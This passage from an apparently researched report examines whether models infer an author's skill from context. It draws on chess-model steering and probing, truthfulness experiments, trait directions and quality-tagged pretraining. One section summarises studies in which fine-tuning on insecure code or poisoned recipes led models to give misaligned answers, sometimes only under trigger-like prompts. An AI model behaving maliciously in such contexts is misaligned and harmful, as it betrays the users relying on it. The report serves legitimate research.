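The multiplier α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α pushes the model toward weak play. When α was too large, the models produced illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen used only settings that kept more than 98% of moves legal. The table shows the models' scores over 5,000 games per condition against the same weak setting of Stockfish. Games with random openings began with 20 randomly chosen moves.

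| Model and opening | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal opening | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal opening | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In normal games, adding the vector helped only slightly. The larger model gained 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of sampling error of about 1.8 points. Karvonen also reports the best result from several settings, which tends to exaggerate a small gain. The smaller model's gain of 5.2 points is more reliable.

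Subtracting the vector had a much larger effect than adding it. By the Elo formula, adding it raised the larger model's rating by about 23 points and the smaller one's by 36, while subtracting it lowered each by about 490. The two interventions were not equally strong, because the best settings for subtraction covered more layers and, in the smaller model, used twice the multiplier. But Karvonen tried a range of settings in both directions, and none raised normal play by anything close to 490 points.

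This resembles the imbalance between expert and novice personas, but the chess models can't have been following an instruction, because they had learned only how games continue. Karvonen suggests that the gain was small because the players in the training data had an average rating of 1,690, which was above the models' own level. In a normal game, the models were probably already predicting players at least as good as they could imitate, so these results give no sign that steering makes a model play better than the people it learned from.

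### Games that begin with random moves

The random openings are the clearest evidence in this report that a context can make a model perform below its capability. The larger model's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7% when games began with 20 random moves, a loss of about 420 Elo points. Adding the skill vector raised the larger model's score to 43.2% and doubled the smaller model's. The vector contains no information about the position, so the models must already have been able to find many of the better moves.

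Karvonen's explanation is that people who open with random moves are usually weak players, so a good predictor should expect more weak moves. To check this, he ran the larger model's skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as played by weak players. Together with the effect of the vector, this result is good evidence that the models had inferred low skill. The figure alone would not be convincing, because the probe was trained on ordinary games and had to choose between two answers.

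Most of the rival explanations from earlier in the report don't fit. The models could not have played badly by copying earlier bad moves, because a move that was bad in one position is usually impossible or harmless a few moves later. The random openings also can't have lowered the scores just by making the games more even, because that would have pulled the scores toward 50%, not down to 17%.

Disruption from unusual input is harder to rule out, as it was in the Codex experiment. But the vector that pushes the model toward strong play restored about half of the lost performance in both models, measured in either percentage points or Elo. It should not have restored that much if disruption were the whole explanation.

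In a blog post about the same experiments, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says he can't tell why the other half remained lost. The models may generalise poorly to strange positions, or a less crude method might have brought out more of their ability.

The skill vector may have helped partly by making the model process the strange positions more like ordinary chess, not only by raising its skill. Games by strong and weak players differ in their openings and in the positions they reach, and an average over 2,000 games includes those differences. Karvonen could have tested this explanation with a second vector, made by subtracting average activations in random games from average activations in normal games between equally rated players. If that vector had helped as much as the skill vector, disruption would be the better explanation.

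### Models that are given the rating

Karvonen's models have to infer the players' skill from the moves, which corresponds to the factor P(s | c) in the formula at the start of the report. Other chess models receive the players' ratings as input, so researchers can use them to study the other factor, P(x | s, c), which describes what a model does given a skill level.

Stating a rating in the input doesn't always affect a model's play. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes an unrelated model with a similar name, trained on games from a wide range of ratings. Changing the stated rating made little difference to how well the model chose moves. The paper suggests that the model may have learned an average way of playing for every rating.

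Later models take in the rating in a form that is easier to use. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a model called Allie also reads a game as a sequence of moves, but it first receives one vector for each player. The vector for a player with rating k is a mixture of two that the model learned in training, one for weak play and one for strong play:

e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

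A player rated 500 gets only the weak vector, a player rated 3000 gets only the strong one, and a player rated 1750 gets an equal mixture. This design specifies in advance the kind of straight line from weak to strong that Karvonen found in models trained without ratings.

Maia-2, Tang and colleagues' model of human play, instead divides ratings into 11 groups and learns a separate vector for each. It takes only the current position and the two players' rating groups as input, not a transcript. Tang and colleagues trained it on 9.1 billion positions from 169 million Lichess games. On their main test, it correctly predicted about 53% of players' moves. Even a perfect model would score well short of 100% on that test, because the same person may play different moves in the same position.

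Changing the player's rating changes the move Maia-2 predicts in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating changes it in at most 6%. In most positions, the model predicts the same move for a beginner as for an expert. It predicts that weak players make mistakes in particular positions, which is more realistic than the all-or-nothing results from personas on trick questions.

### Chess concepts at every rating

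When Maia-2 predicts a blunder, it may have failed to represent something on the board, such as a threat to the queen, or it may have represented the threat without using it to choose the move. Jiao and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these cases. They kept the position and the network's weights fixed and changed only the rating, which they set to the same level for both players.

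The study used 1,147,280 positions that met two conditions. As the rating rose, Maia-2's choice had to switch once from a worse move to the engine's best move and stay there. At the lowest rating, its choice also had to be a blunder, a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Under the study's formula, a 10-point drop from an even position equals a loss of about 110 centipawns, or slightly more than a pawn.

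Next they wrote rules that let a program check the current board for 172 concepts. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether a piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. The others cover king and queen safety, forks and pins, and features such as open files. In 93.6% of the blunder positions, the low-rated choice failed to deal with at least one concept that the high-rated choice handled correctly.

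Jiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each concept and rating after each of Maia-2's two transformer blocks (the layers where the rating enters). Average accuracy on new positions was 96.0% after one block and 95.9% after the other. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by about half a percentage point across ratings. Probes also worked at other ratings, and those trained on the highest rating were still about 93% accurate on the lowest, so the network stores these concepts in nearly the same form at both ends of the scale.

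Maia-2's design makes this less surprising. An earlier part of the network analyses the board before the rating has any influence, and its results carry over into the two blocks. Information about a threatened queen is therefore likely to survive unless the later layers erase it, and the experiment shows that they don't. But a network that took in the rating at the start would have more opportunity to skip the analysis for weak players.

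The concepts also cover only the current board, not planning several moves ahead. Tang and colleagues' own probes suggest that this omission matters. Two simple concepts, whether a player has both bishops and whether the queen can be captured, were equally easy to read at every rating, but Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position was easier to read at higher ratings. Maia-2 may therefore represent simple facts at every rating but evaluate who is winning less accurately at low ones.

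### Recovering the best move from a weak player's state

If the knowledge is still in the network, a small change should be enough to use it. Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters and converts the network's final state of 1,024 numbers into a score for each possible move. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, using the best move as the target at every rating.

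They also tried steering with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each concept, they multiplied the most closely associated features by a factor between 2 and 20. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features. The table shows how often each version chose the best move in positions the researchers had not used for training.

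| Rating | Original Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the output layer removed most of the gap between low and high ratings, and almost all of the improvement was at low ratings. At ratings where the original model had failed, the blunder rate also fell from 52.5% to 8.0%, and the average loss per move fell from 225 centipawns to 62.

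The new layers had seen weak players' states in training, so they might have learned to correct them. To check this, Jiao and colleagues trained another set of layers only on states from the highest rating and applied them at all the others. Accuracy in the lowest band was 80.0%, nearly as high as before. A rule learned from Maia-2's representations of positions for strong players therefore also works on its representations for weak ones.

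Feature steering recovered less, but it shows more directly that the weak moves came from underusing information. Steering left the output layer unchanged, and random features had almost no effect. Accuracy on the concept probes changed by less than one percentage point on average, so steering increased the concepts' effect on the model's moves without making them much easier for the probes to detect.

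Both methods used information that a player doesn't get. The researchers already knew which concept mattered in each position and chose the features or the output layer to match. Amplifying the features for a threatened rook is somewhat like telling a beginner to look at the rook. Beginners often find a good move after such a hint, but we wouldn't usually say they already knew it.

### Selected positions and separate repairs

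The starting accuracy of 14.4% is low partly because of how Jiao and colleagues chose the positions. They used only positions where Maia-2 blundered at the lowest of its 11 rating settings, so accuracy at that setting was zero by definition. All the correct answers in the lowest band must come from the other setting it covers, 1100 to 1199. On ordinary positions, Maia-2 would score much higher at low ratings and have less room to improve.

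The experiments also cover only a minority of positions. Tang and colleagues found that about 22% of positions in their test set switched once from a worse move to the best one as the rating rose, and roughly half of the switching positions that Jiao and colleagues collected began with a blunder. If the two collections are similar, the experiments cover about one position in nine. Maia-2 also handles all of these positions correctly at its highest rating. The results therefore show what happens at lower ratings to skill the model already has, but not what happens in positions that are too hard for it at any rating.

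The repaired output layers did not make Maia-2 stronger in general. When Jiao and colleagues applied a layer trained on one concept to positions involving other concepts, it did worse on average than the original layer in every band from 1200 upward. This suggests that the layers did not simply turn up a single general skill setting, although training each layer on one concept would encourage it to specialise anyway.

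Jiao and colleagues also caution that low skill may not arise in the part of the model they repaired. The original output layer is the same for every rating and doesn't take the rating as input, so the difference between weak and strong play must begin in the two blocks before it. A new output layer can compensate for that difference without showing how the blocks produce it.

### Deeper layers at higher ratings

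*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a newer model that allows a closer look at what a higher rating changes. Maia-3 predicts human moves more accurately than Maia-2 (57.1% against 52.0% on the same test). Like Allie, it represents a rating by mixing a weak and a strong vector, with end points at 0 and 5000. It attaches the mixed vector to every square of the board at the start of the network, so the rating can affect every layer.

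Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied the 23-million-parameter version. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much this changed the score of a particular move. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

Average depth = Σ (layer × effect of its heads) / Σ (effect of its heads)

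For forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once, the average depth increased with every step up in rating. In the eight-layer network, the total increase from the lowest rating to the highest was 0.88 layers for knight forks and about half a layer for pawn, bishop and rook forks.

Growing confidence in good moves does not fully explain the shift, because the average depth of blunders also increased by 0.2 to 0.3 layers as the rating rose, even though blunders became less likely. The shift was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves, so it was no larger for harder puzzles.

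One head in an early layer contributed about equally to forks at every rating. Two later heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest, and together accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. One of them appears to link valuable pieces to squares where a knight could attack them. Litman tentatively suggests that the model relies on basic information from the early head at every level and adds more specialised calculations as the rating rises.

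This partly supports Jiao and colleagues, since the early contribution to forks stays constant while the later processing changes. But it also suggests that, at a low rating, the network may leave some calculations largely undone rather than complete them and ignore the result. The evidence comes from one author and mainly one size of model, although he reports that initial results for the smaller and larger versions agree. Running the 172 concept probes on Maia-3 would test this, because in that model the rating is present before the network analyses the board.

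### From chess to language models

Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models imitate weak authors in the same way. Maia-2 takes an exact rating as input and learned from billions of moves how players at each rating play. A prompt asking for a beginner's work isn't calibrated like this, and the result can miss the intended level by a wide margin, as it did with the simulated fifth-graders in the Norwegian reading tests. Researchers also have no equivalent of the 172 board concepts for checking what a language model represents internally while it writes a bad essay.

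Karvonen's models are a useful intermediate case because they infer skill from text but play a game in which a program can label every position. Researchers could apply the concept probes to these models after random openings. If the probes stayed accurate while the models played badly, the models would still be tracking the board, and inferred low skill could explain more of the loss than the half that the skill vector repaired. If the probes failed, the unusual positions would have also disrupted the models' understanding of the board.

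## One general skill variable or many remembered ways of writing

A chess model has only one skill to estimate, but a language model learns from text by people who may be good at chemistry and bad at spelling. If careless text in the context lowers the quality of the output, the model may be estimating the author's general ability and applying that estimate to whatever comes next. Or it may have matched the context to a familiar kind of text and be continuing it at the quality typical of that kind.

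The general-skill account holds that a model infers a single level of author skill, s, which affects quality in every domain. The register account holds that it has learned many registers, such as physics papers, exam answers and beginners' forum posts, each with its own typical quality, and that the context selects among them. For a context c and a task in domain d, the expected quality Q is:

General skill: Q(d | c) = Σₛ q(s, d) × P(s | c), where q rises with s in every domain

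Registers: Q(d | c) = Σᵣ q(r, d) × P(r | c), where q can follow any pattern

Here q(s, d) is the average quality of work in domain d by writers with skill s, and q(r, d) is the average quality of work in that domain in register r. Both accounts are versions of the mixture at the start of the report, with different hidden variables. They would predict the same results if registers ranged from bad at everything to good at everything. Their predictions differ when a register is good at some things and bad at others. For example, a physics paper by someone still learning English may have poor grammar but good physics, and a horoscope may be well written but false.

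| Test | One general skill | Many registers |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled text before an arithmetic problem | More wrong sums, if poor spellers tend to be worse at arithmetic | More wrong sums only if a familiar register combines the two |
| A request for middling work | Each answer is middling | A mix of good and bad answers, unless a middling register exists |
| Expert content in a novice's style | Possible, because skill and style are separate | Difficult, unless the training text contained it |
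| One internal direction for skill | Changes quality on many tasks | Changes quality only on tasks like those it came from |

A failed test of the first kind would not rule out a general skill variable. Suppose weak programmers misspell 40% of their comments and strong ones 10%, so that one misspelled comment raises the predicted bug rate from 35% to 50%. If both kinds of programmer misspelled equally often, the prediction would stay at 35%, even for a model that estimates general skill perfectly.

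### Spelling mistakes and arithmetic

Bad spelling lowers accuracy in arithmetic, at least when the mistakes are in the problem itself. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) tested models on GSM8K problems written in second-language English, with typos, or with both. Second-language English alone lowered accuracy by about 19 to 22 percentage points. At the highest typo rate, typos alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points for the strongest models and 18 to 19 points for weaker ones.

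General skill would predict this, but the mistakes may just make the problems harder to read. How the two losses combine gives a hint. An estimate of skill changes less and less as evidence accumulates, as the predicted bug rate did in the example of the two kinds of programmer. If odd grammar and typos both worked through one such estimate, the combined loss should usually be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. On average it was almost exactly the sum, although it was smaller for some models at the highest typo rate.

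*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) added typos to as many as 16 tokens in questions that each model had answered correctly, and found that larger models kept more of their accuracy. This would make sense if larger models are better at reading text with typos. If typos lowered accuracy mainly by implying an unskilled writer, larger models should have been better at picking up that cue and might have lost more accuracy.

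In both experiments the mistakes were in the question, and the person who asks a question is usually not the person who answers it. A better test would give a base model a page of problems solved by one author, with correct arithmetic but misspelled words, followed by a cleanly written problem. If accuracy was lower than with a well-spelled version of the page, it could not be because the question was harder to read. Serval's ledger experiment came closer to this design. Its wrong counts had no large effect on copying or addition, which is some evidence against a single general estimate of skill.

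### Truthful authors across topics

Nobody writes reliably about everything, so a model can learn a general notion of a reliable author only by connecting authors who are reliable about different things. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models do this by grouping authors whose text shares features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. They call such a group a persona, but we call it a group of authors to avoid confusion with persona prompts.

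"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" first tests whether a model's internal state can be used to predict a false answer. The researchers gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned open model, and trained linear probes on its activations before it began to answer. The probes predicted whether the answer would be true with at most about 70% accuracy. This is a modest result, because about 60% of Alpaca's answers were false in a related test, so always predicting a false answer would have been nearly as accurate. The probes beat chance in five of the six largest question categories, which suggests that they detected more than the topic. They may have detected how difficult each question was for Alpaca, which wouldn't require the model to represent an author.

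The second test gives stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the other 20%, which share no facts with the first set. They also trained versions on false answers and on two ordinary question-answering datasets. The table shows the percentage of answers the researchers judged true on the remaining TruthfulQA questions and on a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions.

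| Extra training | TruthfulQA | Separate misconceptions test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Training Alpaca on true answers nearly doubled its truthfulness on unrelated questions and also helped in categories left out of the training. A quarter of the training data worked about as well as all of it, which suggests that the training brought out something Alpaca had already learned. Putting 20 true answers in the prompt, without any training, also improved truthfulness substantially.

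Alpaca could have learned a style of answer, such as starting with "No", instead of a general preference for truth. The five-point gain on the separate test after true answers is well within the margin of error of about ten points, but the drop of more than 23 points after false answers is too large to be noise. So the clearest effect beyond TruthfulQA was a decline, as it was with novice personas and the chess skill vector.

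### Whether the training text links one domain to another

Joshi and colleagues trained small models on made-up arithmetic to find out where such a general trait comes from. Each line named an author and gave an equation. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 could give the true answer 5 or the false answer 1. In one version of the data, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other version, every author was right about some operators and wrong about others, and there was little overlap in which operators different authors got right.

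The models then had to predict how a new author would use an operator absent from that author's training data. When the data contained a group of generally truthful authors, the models predicted that a new author who had been truthful so far would be truthful again. Without such a group, they did not do so consistently. They even predicted false answers from the most truthful new author, because the known author with the most similar record was wrong about that operator.

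This is the most informative experiment for choosing between the two accounts, because it shows that the same kind of network can learn either pattern. A model learns a general trait if the parts of that trait are correlated across the authors in its training data. Otherwise, it matches a new author to the most similar one it has seen. We should therefore expect the general skill account to hold where people's skills are correlated, and the register account where they are unrelated.

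Joshi and colleagues also looked at what the models compute before they answer. For the new author who was usually wrong, a probe could read the true answer from the last layer 92.7% of the time, against 47.8% for the answer to an unrelated operation. For the most truthful new author, it could read the false answer 79.3% of the time, against 23.9% for the unrelated operation. The models seemed to compute both answers before giving one, much as Maia-2 represented a threat on the board and still predicted a blunder. But Joshi and colleagues made the true and false answers equally easy to compute. Skilled work is usually harder to produce than unskilled work, so a language model writing as a novice might never compute the right answer.

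### Expert style without expert accuracy

A language model can imitate another model's style without matching its accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The trained models had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT used a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained version. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a trained model explained the difference between two machine-learning methods in the same form as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was entirely wrong.

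Although the style improved, accuracy fell. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 17% to 10% after training on ChatGPT conversations, and the 13-billion-parameter model dropped from 20% to 15%. If the conversations had implied an author who was more competent overall, accuracy should have risen, provided the models had unused knowledge.

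They probably had some. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the models on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, accuracy rose to 22% and 27%. Training on short quiz answers improved quiz accuracy when training on polished conversation had not, which fits the register account. But the benchmark accepts only answers that match the reference exactly, so the conversational models may have lost marks for wordiness. The quiz training may also have taught new facts as well as the right format.

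The opposite combination, correct content in an unskilled voice, appeared in two earlier examples. GPT-4 found Maxi's chocolate while talking like a toddler, and Claude correctly described ancient statues in broken English. Few toddlers or struggling writers in the training text would have given those answers. A strict register account, in which each way of writing comes with a fixed level of quality, does not easily explain this. But the assistant's usual knowledge may have carried over into an unusual voice, in which case the model changed its style without estimating the author's skill.

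Models are less reliable at reproducing more complicated combinations of traits. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao and colleagues described each simulated person with 26 attributes, such as age, politics and hobbies. The models tended to keep only the attributes that carry strong stereotypes. The variety among the simulated people also depended on the task. One model gave nearly uniform answers to a personality questionnaire but used the widest range of answers in moral judgements. The study did not test skill, but its results suggest that a prompt for an unusual author, such as a brilliant chemist who can't spell, may produce writing like that of a more familiar one.

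### Middling authors

A model can produce middling results on average without ever writing like a middling author. In the two-programmer example, the predicted bug rate without context is 35%, though neither programmer has that rate. An experiment therefore has to measure the spread of individual results as well as the average.

The rise in Vicuna's earnings with age in the gambling game is an average over thousands of games, which may be why it looks like a graded skill. The individual people that Weatherhead and colleagues simulated were closer to all-or-nothing. Kang and colleagues offer a possible reason. A short description fits many people, and a model may simulate a different one each time it runs. If it simulates a sharp thinker in one run and a careless one in the next, their average score is middling even though neither individual's score is.

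The chess models Allie and Maia-3 handle intermediate ratings, but their designers built in a scale from weak to strong. Language models have to learn any such scale from text, where exact measures of an author's skill are rare.

### Looking for a direction that means competence

A language model might encode a general skill variable as a single direction in its activations, like the skill vector in Karvonen's chess models. Researchers have mapped directions for many character traits since 2025, but competence has not been among the main ones.

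In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight assistants (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) play 275 roles, from engineer to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and calculated the directions along which the roles differed most. In every model, the largest direction separated roles close to the usual assistant, such as reviewer and consultant, from fantastical ones, such as bard and ghost. The second largest separated collective minds from individuals in Qwen and Llama, and informal roles from systematic ones in Gemma.

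The models seem to have grouped the amateur role by manner more than by ability. In Qwen and Llama it sat near the procrastinator and the teenager, and in Gemma near the bartender and the podcaster. The directions were nearly the same when Gemma's base model processed the answers that the assistant version had written, so they probably come from pretraining.

However, the method was unlikely to reveal differences in competence. One question was what the role thinks of people who take credit for others' work, which an engineer and an amateur can answer equally well. If the model had solved equations or debugged programs in each role, a direction for skill might have been more prominent.

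Most other work on trait directions concerns temperament. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Hallucination is the closest of these to competence, but a model that invents facts less often may only be more cautious. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) finds that some pairs of traits interfere when researchers steer both at once, and concludes that a map describes traits better than a set of sliders.

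Steering also seems to work less well when the output depends on knowledge. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, where coherence fell to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Skill may be more like knowledge than personality in this respect.

The best evidence for a general direction concerns the reader's expertise rather than the author's. Fuentes and Mueller (*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, 2026) made a steering vector from sentences claiming years of study and sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". None of the sentences named a profession. Adding the vector made a model's answers to questions from 20 occupations harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier.

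The same vector affected a different task, in which the model read a job applicant's CV and decided whether to hire them:

| Model | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% hired | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

So models can represent someone's expertise in a way that carries over between occupations and between tasks. Fuentes and Mueller did not measure whether steering made answers more correct, and a model that assumes an expert reader may use longer words without being more accurate. The direction also responded more strongly when the user's profession matched the question. This suggests that the model represents competence at the current task in the same way across fields but assesses it separately for each field.

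### Predicting errors without being able to prevent them

Other researchers have looked for directions that represent correctness itself. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) derived one from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. Qwen2-7B scored 9.1 percentage points higher when steered most strongly toward correctness than when steered most strongly away from it, while random directions had no significant effect. Because the 9.1-point difference is between the two extremes, it doesn't show how far steering can raise the score above the model's default.

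Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, had less success with a tiny model trained to solve number puzzles. The model combines numbers such as 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 to reach a target such as 425, and can backtrack from dead ends. Near the end of a solution, linear probes ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. But steering with the probes' directions did not consistently improve the solutions. Neither did two other kinds of vector, including one optimised specifically to make correct answers more likely.

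A sign that a solution is going wrong therefore may not help a researcher fix it. Learning about authors would also have done little to improve this model's predictions, because one search program had generated all its training examples. Karvonen's chess models were trained on games by players of very different strengths, and the skill vector did change how well those models played. This contrast is consistent with the idea that a model learns a usable skill variable only when its training data contains authors who differ in skill, but the tasks and models differ in too many other ways to confirm that explanation.

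### What insecure code implies about its author

Fine-tuning experiments show that a model can generalise widely from one narrow habit. Betley and colleagues trained assistants on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

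The educational version matters most here. Its code was also insecure, but a teacher who writes such code on request has a different motive from an assistant who slips it in unasked. The models apparently learned something about the kind of author who would write each answer, but they generalised malice rather than poor skill. A flaw in a program can be a sign of either, and the experiment doesn't show that incompetence would spread to other subjects in the same way.

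Later work found that the trait can also be tied to a context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when the insecure code made up 90% of the mix. When a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% if insecure code made up 20% of the mix and 25.0% if it made up 90%. GPT-4.1, trained on the educational version, also gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled its training data.

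The same thing happened with recipes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

As in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the structure of the data determined how widely the trait spread. The model became malicious in general when every training example came from a malicious author, but only in particular settings when harmless examples were mixed in, much as the register account describes. Pretraining data is far more mixed than either dataset, so a model has many chances to learn that some kinds of text are careless and others are not. It is still a guess whether skill behaves like intent in this respect.

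### A few skills that partly overlap

The most plausible account lies between the two extremes. A model could estimate skill separately for a few broad domains, such as mathematics, programming and prose, and let evidence about one domain affect the others to a limited extent. One simple version writes an author's skill in domain d as:

s(d) = √ρ × g + √(1 − ρ) × u(d)

Here g is general ability, u(d) is ability specific to the domain, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the correlation between an author's skills in any two domains. Skills are measured in standard deviations from the average. If a context shows that an author is one standard deviation below average at spelling, the best guess is that they are ρ standard deviations below average at arithmetic. The general-skill account sets ρ to 1. If ρ is 0, knowing how well an author spells doesn't help predict how good they are at arithmetic.

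With a ρ of 0.2, an error would affect output considerably in its own domain and very little elsewhere. This could explain why buggy functions made Codex write worse functions, while Serval's wrong counts did not noticeably affect addition. This value also fits the ranking of Salewski and colleagues' expert personas, though Zheng and colleagues found almost no benefit from matching the role to the subject.

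Some results also suggest divisions within domains. Joshi and colleagues found false answers easier to predict for economics than for stereotypes, and suggest that truthful authors may form much smaller groups. In chess, Jiao and colleagues trained output layers on individual concepts, and these layers helped much less on other concepts. Models may also learn how reliable particular sources are, which would add registers that don't correspond to any one subject.

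Researchers could estimate ρ by planting errors from one domain at a time in a base model's prompts and measuring its output quality in all the others with error-free test questions. They could then compare the results with how strongly the same skills correlate in people's writing. If poor spelling in the prompt lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy about as much as poor spelling predicts poor arithmetic in people, the model would be making a sensible inference about the author. If the spelling had no effect even though the two skills are correlated in people, the register account would be more likely.

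## Training on text labelled by quality

A model trained on unlabelled text has to infer from the text how good an author is. Developers can make this easier by starting each training document with a tag that states its source or quality. The model learns to predict text given the tag, and users then supply the tag for the best text. Chen and colleagues proposed labelling code in this way as a remedy for bugs in Codex's code.

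Quality tags and expert personas both indicate how good the text that follows should be. But a header reading "expert code" predicts good code only to the extent that programmers tend to put it on good code. Developers choose which text gets a quality tag, and they can apply the tag consistently across billions of words.

### Tags compared with filters

Developers more often delete poor text than label it. In the example of the two kinds of programmer, suppose an automatic grader approves 90% of the strong programmers' functions and 20% of the weak ones', whether or not the function has a bug. If developers keep only the approved code, the ideal predictor gives a bug rate of 19%, down from 35%. If they keep all the code and tag it with the grader's verdict, the predicted rate after the "approved" tag is also 19%.

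Quality tags have no advantage over filters for a perfect predictor, so any advantage must come from the limits of real training. Filtering leaves less text to learn from, and it can remove useful information that appears only in poor text. For example, a buggy script may be the only one that uses a rare library. A model that trains on the script with a "poor" tag can learn the library without learning to write such bugs by default. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes that filtering for quality also changes the mix of domains in the data.

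A tag can also describe the text instead of its author. If a tag marks functions that passed their tests, the ideal predictor predicts only bug-free code after it, though even the strong programmers have a bug rate of 10%. A real model would do the same only if it could write correct code every time.

### Control codes

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text labelled with tags called control codes. Most codes named a source, such as Wikipedia, a collection of books or a particular Reddit forum. When prompted with "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a spider under the horror code and a product review under the reviews code.

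Web addresses, including invented ones, also worked as codes. An address for a CNN story about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced text about George W. Bush when the address contained the year 2007 and about Barack Obama when it contained 2014.

None of these codes marked text as well written. The closest was the star rating on product reviews, but a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case, not a badly written review. Keskar and colleagues showed sample texts but did not measure quality.

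Keskar and colleagues also used the model and Bayes' rule to find which code made a given sentence most likely. For "Global warming is a lie.", the top-ranked code was for a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was for a forum for simple explanations. They warn that this kind of attribution does not measure whether a statement is true.

### Markers for good and bad text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to rate how well each sentence or line of code in the training text met a standard, then put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. To generate text, they prompted the model with the good marker and blocked the bad one. They compared this method with ordinary training, three other methods that used the scores, and filtering, which dropped the worst documents and repeated the rest to keep the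 amount of training equal. All the models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

For offensive language, the markers worked best. They lowered the average toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. They also held up fairly well when Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that would provoke offensive replies. The worst prompt it found for the ordinary model, a string of insults, led to replies with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the worst prompt it found for the model with markers. A stated standard can therefore outweigh much of what the context implies, at least for offensive language.

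The results for code were less favourable. The standard was PEP 8, the Python style guide, which concerns layout more than correctness. The markers reduced style violations, but filtering reduced them further. On HumanEval, which tests whether programs work, the model trained with markers did worse than the ordinarily trained one. Among the methods that used the scores, only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts passed.

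Asking for tidy code did not improve correctness, though it should have if tidy code implied a skilled programmer. This result fits better with the idea that models learn separate ways of writing than with the idea that they learn one general skill. But the test is weak because models this small solve few programming problems with any prompt.

Korbak and colleagues also found that markers work better when used from the start of training than when added later. When the aim was to avoid revealing personal information, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers throughout and 0.0018 with markers only in the second half of training.

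### Learning which sources to remember

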